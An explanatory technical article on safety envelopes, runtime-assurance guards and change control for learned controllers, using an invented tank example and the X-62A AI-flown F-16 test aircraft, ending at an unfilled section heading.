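# Safety envelopes for autonomous control systems and change control for reward functions

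## Control loops, safety envelopes and change control: the terms and a worked example

An autonomous control system is software that runs a physical process, such as filling a tank or flying an aircraft, without a person deciding each action. Engineers normally write down what the software may never do and build a simpler system that takes over when the software fails. The written part is the safety envelope, the set of limits on states, commands and operating conditions within which the system must stay. These limits depend on facts about the equipment that change over the life of a plant, such as how fast a valve closes or how far off a gauge can be. An envelope therefore needs change control, the procedure by which people propose a change, analyse its effects, approve it, test it, record it and, if necessary, reverse it.

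Both are much older than machine learning, but they have become more pressing as learned software has moved closer to the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, covers the computers that control physical equipment in critical infrastructure. It notes that some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that sit beside the machines, already run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as keeping a process in a known safe state. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time, bypasses of safety processes, and production changes that make a model less accurate than it was when tested.

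### The parts of a guarded control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a controller measures a process, computes a command and sends it to an actuator, a device that moves something. For example, to control the level in a tank, a gauge measures the level, the controller computes how far open the inlet valve should be, and a motor moves the valve. The cycle starts again a moment later.

A loop with a safety envelope has two controllers. The primary controller normally runs the process. It is capable, but nobody has fully verified it, often because it is a neural network too complicated to analyse. It can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds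 before an automatic system rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive. The fallback controller, which performed this recovery, is a simpler, better verified controller or a bare shutdown action that takes over from the primary. On the F-16 it can only roll upright and pull up, and on a tank it might just shut the inlet.

The guard sits between the primary controller and the actuator. It admits, alters or rejects the primary controller's commands, and it can hand control to the fallback. The monitor is the part of the guard that compares measurements with limits. A watchdog is a cruder device, a timer that forces a takeover when an expected signal does not arrive in time. That signal is usually a "heartbeat", which a healthy component sends briefly at regular intervals. A trip is one forced takeover or shutdown, whether a guard, a watchdog or a separate safety system causes it.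 The demand rate is how often in a given period the process needs the fallback or the safety system to act.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a guard needs no knowledge of how the primary controller works. The safety proof has to cover the small parts, and under the right conditions the guarantee still holds if the controller is replaced. They caution that the arrangement should increase confidence in safety but does not remove the need for some initial confidence in the primary controller.

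A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a learned controller turns measurements into commands. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the policy to maximize its total score. The reward function is the formula that scores behaviour, and so determines what the controller is trained to achieve. For a tank, it might give one point for every second that the level stays within 0.1 m of a target and subtract a little for every movement of the valve. The running plant need not contain this formula, but an engineer who edits it and retrains the controller may get a policy that holds the level closer to a limit. The reward function should therefore be a controlled artifact, an item that has an owner and a version number and that people may alter only through change control. So should the trip settings, the fallback's program and the envelope itself.

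### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The state of a process is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a tank, these are the level and the valve position. The safe set contains the acceptable states. A system with inertia or delay can leave the safe set even if a guard trips at its edge.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it has broken no limit, but no driver or braking system can prevent the crash. A car at speed *v* with maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is about 100 metres at 100 miles per hour and a deceleration equal to gravity. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system acceptable, and the car left it about 100 metres from the wall.

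The trigger set is smaller still. Despite its name, it contains the states in which the guard does not force a takeover, so the trip happens when the state leaves the set. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint on learned control of mobile networks, Al-Eryani (2026) states that the trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, and the recoverable set inside the safe set. He calls treating the recoverable set as the safe set a common error in applied work. He describes a monitor that trips on a state from which the fallback cannot recover as "late by construction". The names vary across the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that break no limit the constraint set and use "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which the system can stay safe.

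The recoverable set depends on the fallback and the equipment it acts through. If an engineer fits a weaker actuator, the recoverable set shrinks, even though the limits stay the same. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it could not undo what that controller did. If the fallback is strong enough to hold the state at the boundary of the safe set, the recoverable set and the safe set are the same, as they would be for a tank with a valve that shut instantly.

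The fallback also has to work with whatever information is left after the trip. If a monitor trips because a camera has failed, a fallback that steers by the camera is useless. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023; MPC is model predictive control, which plans commands by simulating ahead) accounts for this by defining a recovery set as a set of states that a policy can keep the system in using only the measurements that remain reliable. Its example is a flying robot that has landed. With zero height, speed and command, the robot stays safe without measuring anything. Shutting the inlet valve also keeps the tank safe without measurements, at least while no other pipe feeds it.

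How much smaller the trigger set should be than the recoverable set depends partly on how often the monitor runs. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the monitor runs once per period Δ and hands over control whenever the system could leave the safe set in less than 2Δ. If the check passes, the system cannot leave the safe set before the next check or for a full period after it.

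*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows with a counterexample, however, that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out safe uses of the primary controller. Guards that work by prediction rule out more of them. In every cycle, some of these guards compute all the states that the system could reach over the next few seconds, and trip if any of them is hazardous. The computed region is usually larger than the real one. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this causes premature takeovers, but tighter methods are mostly too slow to run online, and the system loses its assurance when a prediction takes longer than the sampling period.

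Early trips can lose output, and they can also lead operators to switch the safety system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16's ground avoidance system, one pilot indicated that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a criterion that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

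### A tank with a limit of 10 metres

In this invented example, liquid enters a tank through one valve, and the level must never pass 10 m. In the worst case, with the valve wide open and nothing flowing out, the level rises 0.05 m per second. A learned controller sets the valve. The fallback shuts it, which takes 20 s from fully open, and the flow falls at a constant rate during that time. The guard checks the level once a second and may need another second to take control of the valve. The gauge can be wrong by up to 0.1 m in either direction.

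We calculate the trip setting by working backwards from 10 m. While the valve closes, the inflow averages half its starting value, so the level rises a further 0.05 × 20 / 2 = 0.5 m. The recoverable set therefore ends at a true level of 9.5 m. Sampling and switchover take up to 2 s, during which the level can rise 0.1 m, and the gauge may read 0.1 m low. The trip setting is therefore 10 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 9.3 m.

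Working through the sequence forwards confirms the 9.3 m trip point. When the gauge reads 9.3 m, the true level is 9.4 m. Two seconds later the level is at 9.5 m and the valve starts to move, and 20 s after that the flow stops with the level at exactly 10 m. A guard that tripped at a reading of 10 m would let the liquid reach 10.7 m. Even a trip at a reading of 9.5 m, the edge of the recoverable set, would let it reach 10.2 m.

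In symbols, with limit *H*, worst rate of rise *r*, closing time *c*, delay *d* and gauge error *e*, the trip belongs at

*H* − *r*(*c*/2 + *d*) − *e*.

A second of delay uses up twice as much height as a second of closing time, because the inflow runs at full rate during the delay. Smoothing a noisy gauge adds to the delay. A guard that averages its last five readings is in effect acting on the level from two seconds ago, and at the worst-case inflow that lag takes up another 0.1 m. Al-Eryani notes that in monitors that estimate the state from a window of past samples, the lag counts towards the delay, and tuning to reduce false alarms uses up the same margin.

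Real tanks work the same way. In 2005, a petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, overflowed for some forty minutes during a routine import from a pipeline, and a huge explosion followed, according to EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report*. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group published in 2009 in response, contains worked examples. One is a tank 20 m high that holds about 10,000 m³ and fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. The site's claimed time from the trip until all flow stops is two minutes, in which 40 m³ enters and the level rises 0.08 m. The trip is therefore set at 19.92 m, though according to the standards, surges and thermal expansion may call for a larger margin. An alarm for the operators is set lower, at 19.72 m, because they need five minutes to respond.

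The real tank has thinner margins than the invented one only because it fills so slowly. The same document calls the edge of the recoverable set the "point of no return" and says that an operator responding to an alarm should be able to observe, diagnose, plan and act before the process reaches it.

Two of the assumptions in the invented tank deserve some suspicion. One is the straight line. A valve that passes nearly full flow until the last few degrees of its travel would let the level rise by almost 1.0 m in the same 20 s, and the trip would then be about half a metre too high. The other is the bounded gauge error, since a gauge that has stuck, or that somebody is manipulating, can be wrong by any amount. Al-Eryani proves a condition for this. With noiseless measurements, a monitor that never interrupts a system inside its trigger set can keep it safe against *q* arbitrarily corrupted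 measurement channels exactly when the state can still be worked out after the removal of any 2*q* of them. (The proof assumes that the bad controller can actually drive the system into the states that the corruption hides.)

For a single level and several identical gauges, this amounts to voting, and it takes three gauges to outvote one false reading. With only two, the guard can still trip on the higher reading. That is safe as long as at least one gauge is accurate, but it lets anyone who controls a gauge shut the inlet at will. Al-Eryani's simulations show the same tradeoff. Under one attack, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred estimate let the state leave the safe set at step 16, while one that acted on the worst state consistent with the measurements tripped at step 13, with the state at 0.58 of the limit.

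### When the monitor hangs

The 9.3 m figure assumes that the monitor is running. Suppose the monitor shares a processor with the primary controller, and the processor hangs. The valve stays where the last command left it, perhaps wide open. The level passes 9.3 m and nothing happens, because no program is checking it.

A watchdog, a timer separate from the processor, covers this case. The processor resets it in every healthy cycle. If no reset arrives within the timeout, the watchdog takes control of the valve from the processor and shuts it. Switchover takes 1 s. The response time no longer includes the one-second sampling delay, because the watchdog does not wait for a reading.

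The longest tolerable timeout depends on the level when the hang begins, so the tank needs an operating ceiling, the highest level the primary controller may hold in normal operation. If the ceiling is a reading of 9.0 m, the true level may be 9.1 m. The level rises another 0.5 m while the valve closes, which leaves 0.4 m, or 8 s, before the valve must start to move. Switchover takes 1 s of that, so the timeout can be at most 7 s.

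That figure holds only if the level is at or below the ceiling when the processor hangs. At a reading just under 9.3 m, the same calculation allows a timeout of 1 s, which is no longer than the normal interval between two readings, so the timer would trip on trivial delays. An excursion above the ceiling and a hang may also have the same cause, such as a software fault that first drives the level up and then freezes the processor, so the combination may be less unlikely than the rarity of each suggests. It is better to run the monitor on a separate processor. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants overfill protection to be physically and electrically separate from the tank's ordinary gauging, and with a separate monitor the trip at 9.3 m still works if the primary controller hangs.

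### A slower valve

Some years later a maintenance crew replaces the inlet valve with one that closes in 40 s. They may have a good reason, since fast closure can send a pressure surge back along the pipework, and the Process Safety Leadership Group asks for shut-off valves that close without causing one. The new valve fits the pipe, passes the same flow and shuts on command.

The rise during closure is now 0.05 × 40 / 2 = 1.0 m, so the recoverable set ends at 9.0 m, but the trip is still at 9.3 m. The trigger set is now partly outside the recoverable set, and in the worst case a trip that works as designed ends with the liquid at 10.5 m. A hang at the operating ceiling also ends at 10.5 m. A shorter timeout would not fix this, because a true level of 9.1 m plus a further rise of 1.0 m already exceeds the limit.

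To restore the envelope, the trip must drop to 10 − 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 8.8 m. The ceiling must drop too, because it is now above the trip and because keeping the watchdog's 7 s timeout requires a ceiling of 8.5 m.

| | 20 s valve | 40 s valve |
|---|---|---|
| Level limit | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Rise while the valve closes | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Rise during sampling and switchover | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Gauge error | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
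| Trip setting | 9.3 m | 8.8 m |
| Operating ceiling for a 7 s timeout | 9.0 m | 8.5 m |

The plant loses half a metre of usable height, which the owner might or might not accept in return for gentler closure. In the story, nobody knows there is a choice to make. The crew changed no software or settings, and the tank fills and empties as before. The fault will show only when the inlet has to shut from wide open at worst inflow, which could be years away. The Process Safety Leadership Group calls for proof tests before and after maintenance, but an ordinary test might miss the fault if it checks only that the valve shuts and doesn't time the closure.

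One company in the Leadership Group's examples did roughly that. It timed its emergency responses in real exercises, recorded the results in its tank records, and committed to reviewing them whenever a relevant change occurred. For clarity, it then used a conservative ten minutes for every tank.

Software can also enforce such an assumption. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes an arbiter between AI agents that adjust a mobile network (RAN stands for radio access network). The arbiter is stable only if its dwell time, the minimum time a decision stands, exceeds the delay around the loop. The estimated delay is about 7 s and the dwell time is 8 s, and the test software does not start a run if the dwell time is below the estimate. A production system that delivers commands differently would have to measure that part of the delay again. The equivalent for the tank would be a guard that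 times every closure and keeps the inlet shut if the last one took longer than 20 s.

### What a specification must contain

The crew could have known that closing time mattered only if somebody had written it down next to the number that depends on it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) organises a safety argument around such records. It calls for a model of the domain in which the system may operate, a concept of safe operation within that domain, proof that the system can recognise the domain's boundary, and a minimum-risk strategy for when the system is outside it. A shorter list is enough for a single guarded loop, and it can be filled in from the tank example.

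- Limits, with units and margins. "Maximum 10 m" is too little. The entry should say that 10 m is a true level, that the trip stands at a reading of 9.3 m, and that the difference consists of 0.5 m for closure, 0.1 m for delay and 0.1 m for gauge error. With the parts listed separately, anyone can redo the sum when one of them changes.

- Assumptions about the plant and the sensors. These are the worst inflow, the closing time and the straight-line closure, the single inlet, and the bound on the gauge's error, each with the date and method of its last measurement. Time budgets go here too. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) gives the general form for networks: the time to decide, the time to check the decision and the time to enforce it must together fit within one control period, so the check gets only what the other two leave over.

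- Trigger conditions. The tank has two, a reading of 9.3 m and seven seconds without a heartbeat. The entry should also say when a trip must not happen and who may suspend it. The F-16 system, for example, may not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. On fuel tanks, the Process Safety Leadership Group advises against any override while a tank is filling. If one is unavoidable, it needs a risk assessment, a time limit, an authorised signature and a handover between shifts.

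- The fallback, and the states it works from. Shutting the inlet works from any true level up to 9.5 m with the 20 s valve, and up to 9.0 m with the 40 s valve. It needs no gauge. It does need a valve that closes when the power fails, or a backup supply.

- Conditions for handing control back. If the guard returned the valve to the primary controller as soon as the reading fell below 9.3 m, the valve might open and shut over and over, with wear on the actuator and a fresh demand on the fallback each time. A gap between the two thresholds prevents this, say a trip at 9.3 m and a return at 8.9 m. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it stays with the fallback until a separate release condition holds. The F-16 latches only until its path is clear of the ground, since a pilot needs the aircraft back quickly. A tank can wait, and the Process Safety Leadership Group rules out automatic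 reset of the shut-off valve altogether.

- An owner: a named person or post that must approve any change to the entries above, and whose approval a work order for the inlet valve has to carry before anyone unbolts the old one.

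## The X-62A test aircraft: fixed safety limits around changing flight software

The hypothetical tank became unsafe when a crew changed the equipment but not the trip setting. On the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for experiments, engineers can instead replace the primary controller between flights while the trips and the fallback stay the same.

The X-62A, better known as VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), has flown since the 1990s. It was originally used to imitate other aircraft, so that a test pilot could feel how a transport or business jet handles from a fighter's cockpit. Imitating them already required a way to let unproven software fly the aircraft and a quick way to take back control.

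### How an AI agent gets control

The X-62A keeps the F-16's own flight control computer. The VISTA Simulation System, which makes the aircraft respond like another type, runs alongside that computer, according to *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* by Calspan, the contractor that supports the aircraft. An upgrade finished in 2022 added a Lockheed Martin system that hosts AI agents from different developers.

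Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes how a test flight works. The safety pilot, an F-16 instructor with special training, sits in the back and flies to the right altitude and speed. The person in front, who needs no flying qualification, loads the simulation, and the safety pilot engages it. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button in the cockpit starts autonomous flight. The safety pilot can shut off the experimental systems at any point, which returns the jet to ordinary F-16 controls.

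Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning in simulators. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's account of its work on the aircraft, reports millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. In December 2022 two programs flew their agents on the X-62A for the first time. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), practised dogfights against simulated opponents. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's program practised navigation and longer-range fights.

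In September 2023, an ACE agent fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while an agent pursued a manned aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour, according to Copp (2024) in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

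### The safety trips

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors over 200 limits and that the 2022 upgrade did not change it. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A, told the outlet that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

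The public accounts do not list the 200 limits or their settings. Calspan's brochure *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) divides them into limits of the simulation system and limits of the airplane. Aircraft limits of this kind normally include load factor (g-force), airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The brochure also describes the automatic monitor as quad-redundant, meaning it has four parallel channels, so one faulty channel need not determine the outcome.

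In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test on this aircraft or a similarly equipped Learjet. They explain that the simulation system confines experiments to a smaller envelope inside the F-16's full envelope, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. In the terms used for the tank, the trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, and the distance between them has to allow for the time before recovery takes effect.

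After a safety trip, the X-62A's ordinary flight control computer makes the aircraft handle like an F-16 again, and the pilot then decides where to fly it. On other F-16s, the automatic ground avoidance system completes the recovery itself.

The upgrade left the trips alone but changed much of the system around them, including the computers and their operating system. The team therefore flew tests in autumn 2022 to show that the F-16's flight controls still worked with the new systems attached. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that this early testing "was proving that none of that broke". The tests served the same purpose as timing the tank's new valve. Boeing, by contrast, did no new safety analysis when it widened a limit on the 737 MAX.

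### Limits on the aircraft and rules of the exercise

A dogfight also has rules that protect the other aircraft and keep both away from the ground. According to Shield AI, the "knock-it-off" criteria for breaking off an engagement include descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft. These limits are much tighter than any the airframe imposes, since an F-16 can fly well at 5,000 feet.

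These rules need different information from the safety trips. A monitor can check load factor from the aircraft's own sensors, but to check separation it also needs the other aircraft's position. In the test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed, the trips protect the aircraft's own envelope, and a separate guard handles collisions and the boundary of the airspace. In an earlier experiment, in 2015, VISTA carried an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions, but the system only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot had the main responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft.

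The pilot had little time to intervene in the 2023 dogfights. If Kohler's 1,200 miles per hour is the closing speed, the gap between two aircraft flying straight at each other would shrink by 1,760 feet every second, going from 2,000 feet to 1,000 in under 0.6 seconds. Nobody can reliably notice a problem, decide and act in that time. Safety in a head-on pass therefore depended mostly on the planned geometry and the agent's own behaviour, which the team built up gradually, with defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones.

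Test pilots told Shield AI's engineers that the agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range. The engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The change made a breach of the separation limit less likely, but it did not add a safeguard to stop one.

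### Agents changed within hours

According to Kohler, the ACE team made over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Lines of code are a crude measure, because they don't show how many different agents flew, and a retrained neural network can behave quite differently without any new code. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that in December 2022 engineers switched algorithms on board in minutes, and that its own team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. The Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* puts the fastest cases at 14 hours.

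The laboratory's team credited the safety trips for this speed. Calspan had already argued in its 2005 brochure that engineers could make quick changes to the simulation system without extensive verification because it was not critical to safety of flight. Kohler's term "flight-critical" can also be right, in the sense that the agent's code was flying the aircraft and its errors would reach the control surfaces. An error would endanger the aircraft only if the trips and the pilot also failed. Gray told The Air Current that the school rated all of these tests "low risk", which means no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

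Shield AI still required new agents to pass tests in simulation and then on real aircraft hardware before any supervised flight. It expected them to win more than 90% of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Those thresholds are for judging whether an agent is worth flying. The published accounts do not name the person who approves a new agent or explain which changes would require reviewing the trips again.

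They also give no count of automatic trips or of broken exercise rules. Kohler reports that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but automatic trips can happen without it. Shield AI mentions "near-zero safety violations" as a priority but gives no figure. Without knowing how often the guard tripped, it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from good agents and how much from the guard. Zero trips in 21 flights would be an encouraging sign about the agents, but would leave the trips almost untested against learned software. Frequent trips with clean recoveries would be better evidence that the guard works.

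Air Force Materiel Command cites 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. This record is probably the best argument for keeping the safety limits fixed while the flight software changes, but it covers only the controllers that have flown. To work with any controller, a guard must trip early enough for the fastest approach to a limit that any controller could command. Proving that it does requires formal conditions on the guard, the fallback and the aircraft.

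### A guard that blends instead of switching

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that switching abruptly to a backup manoeuvre can be too restrictive for an aircraft that has to work at the edge of its envelope. In September 2024 they flew a different kind of guard on the X-62A, with a human pilot as the primary controller, deliberately trying to break the limits.

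Their guard repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the simulated path, and treats the state as unsafe if the turn would not finish within the allowed time. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, *h*)).

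Far from a limit, *h* is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies the aircraft. At *h* = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late the guard intervenes, since the pilot and the backup have equal weight when *h* = 0.69/β. The pilot regains authority smoothly as soon as the margin grows again.

The guard completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and turned it away from a geofence (a boundary drawn on the map) while the pilot kept rolling towards the boundary. But the guard began to act rather far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down there as control passed back and forth.

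The load factor also exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The engineers had enforced this limit only by capping the command, which would have been enough if the aircraft followed commands with the simple lag in their model, but its real response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding an extra margin or using a better model.

### The 2026 tests

In a more recent project, Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on an agent that evades missiles, which requires violent manoeuvres near the limits of the aircraft's envelope. The Aviationist, quoting the company's February 2026 release, reports over 100 test points and software updates within hours. A test pilot on board could disengage the agent. The students also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor whether an agent performs in the air as it did in simulation. Such monitoring could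 reveal a bad agent before it reaches a limit.

In April 2026 an agent steered using a real sensor for the first time in this series of tests. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, with an infrared pod supplying the target's position. Integration and ground testing took three months, which is fast for a fighter but far slower than the hours needed to update an agent. The difference suggests that the trips speed up changes to the agent more than changes to the aircraft's hardware.

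A parallel campaign tested added safety constraints that keep an AI system within limits set by its operators, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. An automatic safeguard might therefore enforce some of the exercise rules now left to the pilot's judgement, but the published descriptions are too brief to show how the constraints work or whether they ever intervened. The aircraft is due to receive a new radar and more computing power next. New equipment can alter an aircraft's weight and balance, so limits proven in the 1990s may no longer fit after each addition.

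### ASTM F3269

Civil aviation has a published standard for this kind of arrangement. ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, issued F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft more generally. F3269 is a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of a "complex function", its term for a primary controller that developers cannot verify to the usual level by conventional methods.

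The standard allows such a function on board if the system also has a guard and one or more fallbacks, called recovery functions. The guard consists of a safety monitor and a switch, and another component manages the data the monitor relies on. The developer must verify these safeguards to a level that fits the hazard and show that the monitor acts early enough for the recovery to work.

An ASTM standard has no legal force by itself. A manufacturer can use it for certification only where an aviation authority accepts it as a means of compliance, and it is unclear whether the US Federal Aviation Administration or its European counterpart has accepted F3269 in general. The X-62A does not resolve this question, because military aircraft do not need civil certification and the Air Force, in its accounts, credits the safety trips rather than the standard.

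### How far the case carries over

The X-62A can hand control to a safety pilot on board, a fallback that few other systems have. At the end of 2022, only three people were qualified to fly it from the back seat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, argues that the aircraft takes too much money and time to support a planned fleet of over a thousand combat drones. It also objects that the X-62A used no real sensors, but that objection predates the infrared intercepts. Such drones have nobody on board to take over, so exceeding a safety limit would have to trigger an automatic recovery. Somebody would have to verify that recovery as carefully as the Air Force trains its safety pilots.

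The test range also excludes many hazards that the guard would otherwise have to handle. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues assume daylight, good visibility and no nearby traffic except a photo aircraft at a safe distance. If any other aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it leaves. An air taxi over a city could not hand back control whenever another aircraft appeared.

Altitude may matter most, because it gives the aircraft time to recover. At the rate the F-16 with the unconscious pilot fell, falling 10,000 feet would take about eleven seconds, long enough for a trip to stabilize the aircraft and for a pilot to pull up. During a landing, the same trip could come a few dozen feet above the runway, where there may be no time for a gradual recovery. The recoverable set is then much smaller, and limits proven at altitude would have to be worked out again.

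## When a guard's guarantee survives replacement of the controller

Engineers could replace agents on the X-62A within hours because its safety trips did not depend on which agent was flying. Since the 1990s, control theorists have studied the conditions under which a guard has this property. In principle, a guard's guarantee can survive any replacement of the primary controller, even by a hostile one, but some widely used guards do not meet the conditions.

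### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind, began as a way to upgrade software. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described it in 1998 as a way for engineers to safely install a new controller in a running control system. The new controller serves as the primary and a trusted controller serves as the fallback. The guard switches to the fallback before the plant leaves the recoverable set.

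The robot framework *SOTER* uses a version of this rule that looks two check periods (2Δ) ahead. It also has a return set, a smaller set inside the safe set from which the primary controller may safely take over again. At every check, the guard does the following:

1. If the fallback is in control and the state is in the return set, it hands control to the primary controller.
2. If the primary controller is in control and some sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, it hands control to the fallback.
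3. Otherwise it changes nothing.

This keeps the system in the safe set under three conditions. Both controllers must run at least once per period. The fallback must be able to keep the system in the safe set forever, starting from any state in that set, so here the safe set and the recoverable set are the same. From any state in the return set, no sequence of commands may take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

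For example, if Δ is 0.1 s and the check at time zero passes, the system stays in the safe set until 0.2 s. If the next check, at 0.1 s, fails, the fallback runs at least once before 0.2 s and keeps the system in the safe set from then on. If that check passes, the same argument applies again from 0.1 s.

The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, because the guard's check covers every command the controller could send. An engineer can therefore replace the controller without repeating the proof, if they know that the new one can send only commands the check already covers. If the new controller can also start a second pump, the old calculation of what could happen within 2Δ does not cover that command.

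The guard reduces performance somewhat. In one test, a drone took 10 s on average to fly between four points with an unguarded controller that could hit obstacles, and 24 s with the fallback alone. It took 14 s when the guard switched between that controller and the fallback.

A replacement can also change how often the guard intervenes. Engineers usually calculate the recoverable set with approximations that make it too small, and a new controller may more often steer the plant into recoverable states that the approximations left out. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues let the guard enlarge the set during operation. When a command would lead outside the known set, the guard computes what the fallback would do from there and adds those states if it can prove that the fallback would keep the plant safe.

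They tried this with three primary controllers on a model of two connected water tanks. The water level in either tank may not exceed 0.8 m, and if the level in the second tank falls below 0.12 m, it must return to 0.3 m within 30 time units. Over 500 control cycles, the set grew differently for each controller. Since every addition is based on a proof about the fallback, any later controller could use those additions too.

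### Barrier-function filters and shields

A control barrier function filter alters commands instead of switching controllers. It uses a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the set where the system must stay, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the system moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the command, the filter accepts a command only if

∇*h*(*x*) · *F*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −γ *h*(*x*).

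The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* is large, so the system is allowed to approach the edge quickly. On the edge, the right side is zero, so *h* must not fall any further. This follows from Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues state as follows: under some regularity conditions, a system that starts in such a set stays there exactly when *h* never decreases on the edge.

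In every cycle the filter takes the command *u*<sub>des</sub> that the primary controller wants and solves a small optimisation:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² over all commands *u* that the actuator can carry out and that satisfy the inequality.

If the wanted command already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unaltered. If not, the filter sends the nearest command that does.

Suppose first that the tank's valve acts instantly, so the command is the rate at which the level rises. With a limit of 10 m, *h* is the remaining height, and with γ = 0.1 per second the level may rise by at most a tenth of that height per second. At 9 m the filter allows 0.1 m per second, which is more than the inlet can deliver, so it leaves every command unchanged. At 9.8 m it allows 0.02 m per second, so it reduces a request for 0.03 to 0.02 and leaves a request for 0.01 unchanged.

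The real valve is slow, so *h* must also subtract the height the tank gains while the valve closes. If the level is rising at rate *q*, and closing the valve reduces that rate by *a* every second, this height is *q*²/(2*a*), the same formula as for the braking car. For the 20 s valve, starting wide open, the height is 0.5 m, as before. The 40 s valve halves *a* and doubles the height, so a filter that still used the old value of *a* would let the level pass its limit, whichever controller was running.

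Shields do a similar job for systems with a finite list of states and actions, often during reinforcement learning. Before training starts, a program treats control as a game between the controller and its environment, and marks every state that breaks a limit. It then marks every state where, whatever the controller does, the environment's response could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

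A policy trained with a shield never encountered the accidents that the shield prevented, so it may not have learned to avoid them. Removing the shield after training therefore changes the envelope, even if the policy stays the same.

### Why testing commands one at a time fails

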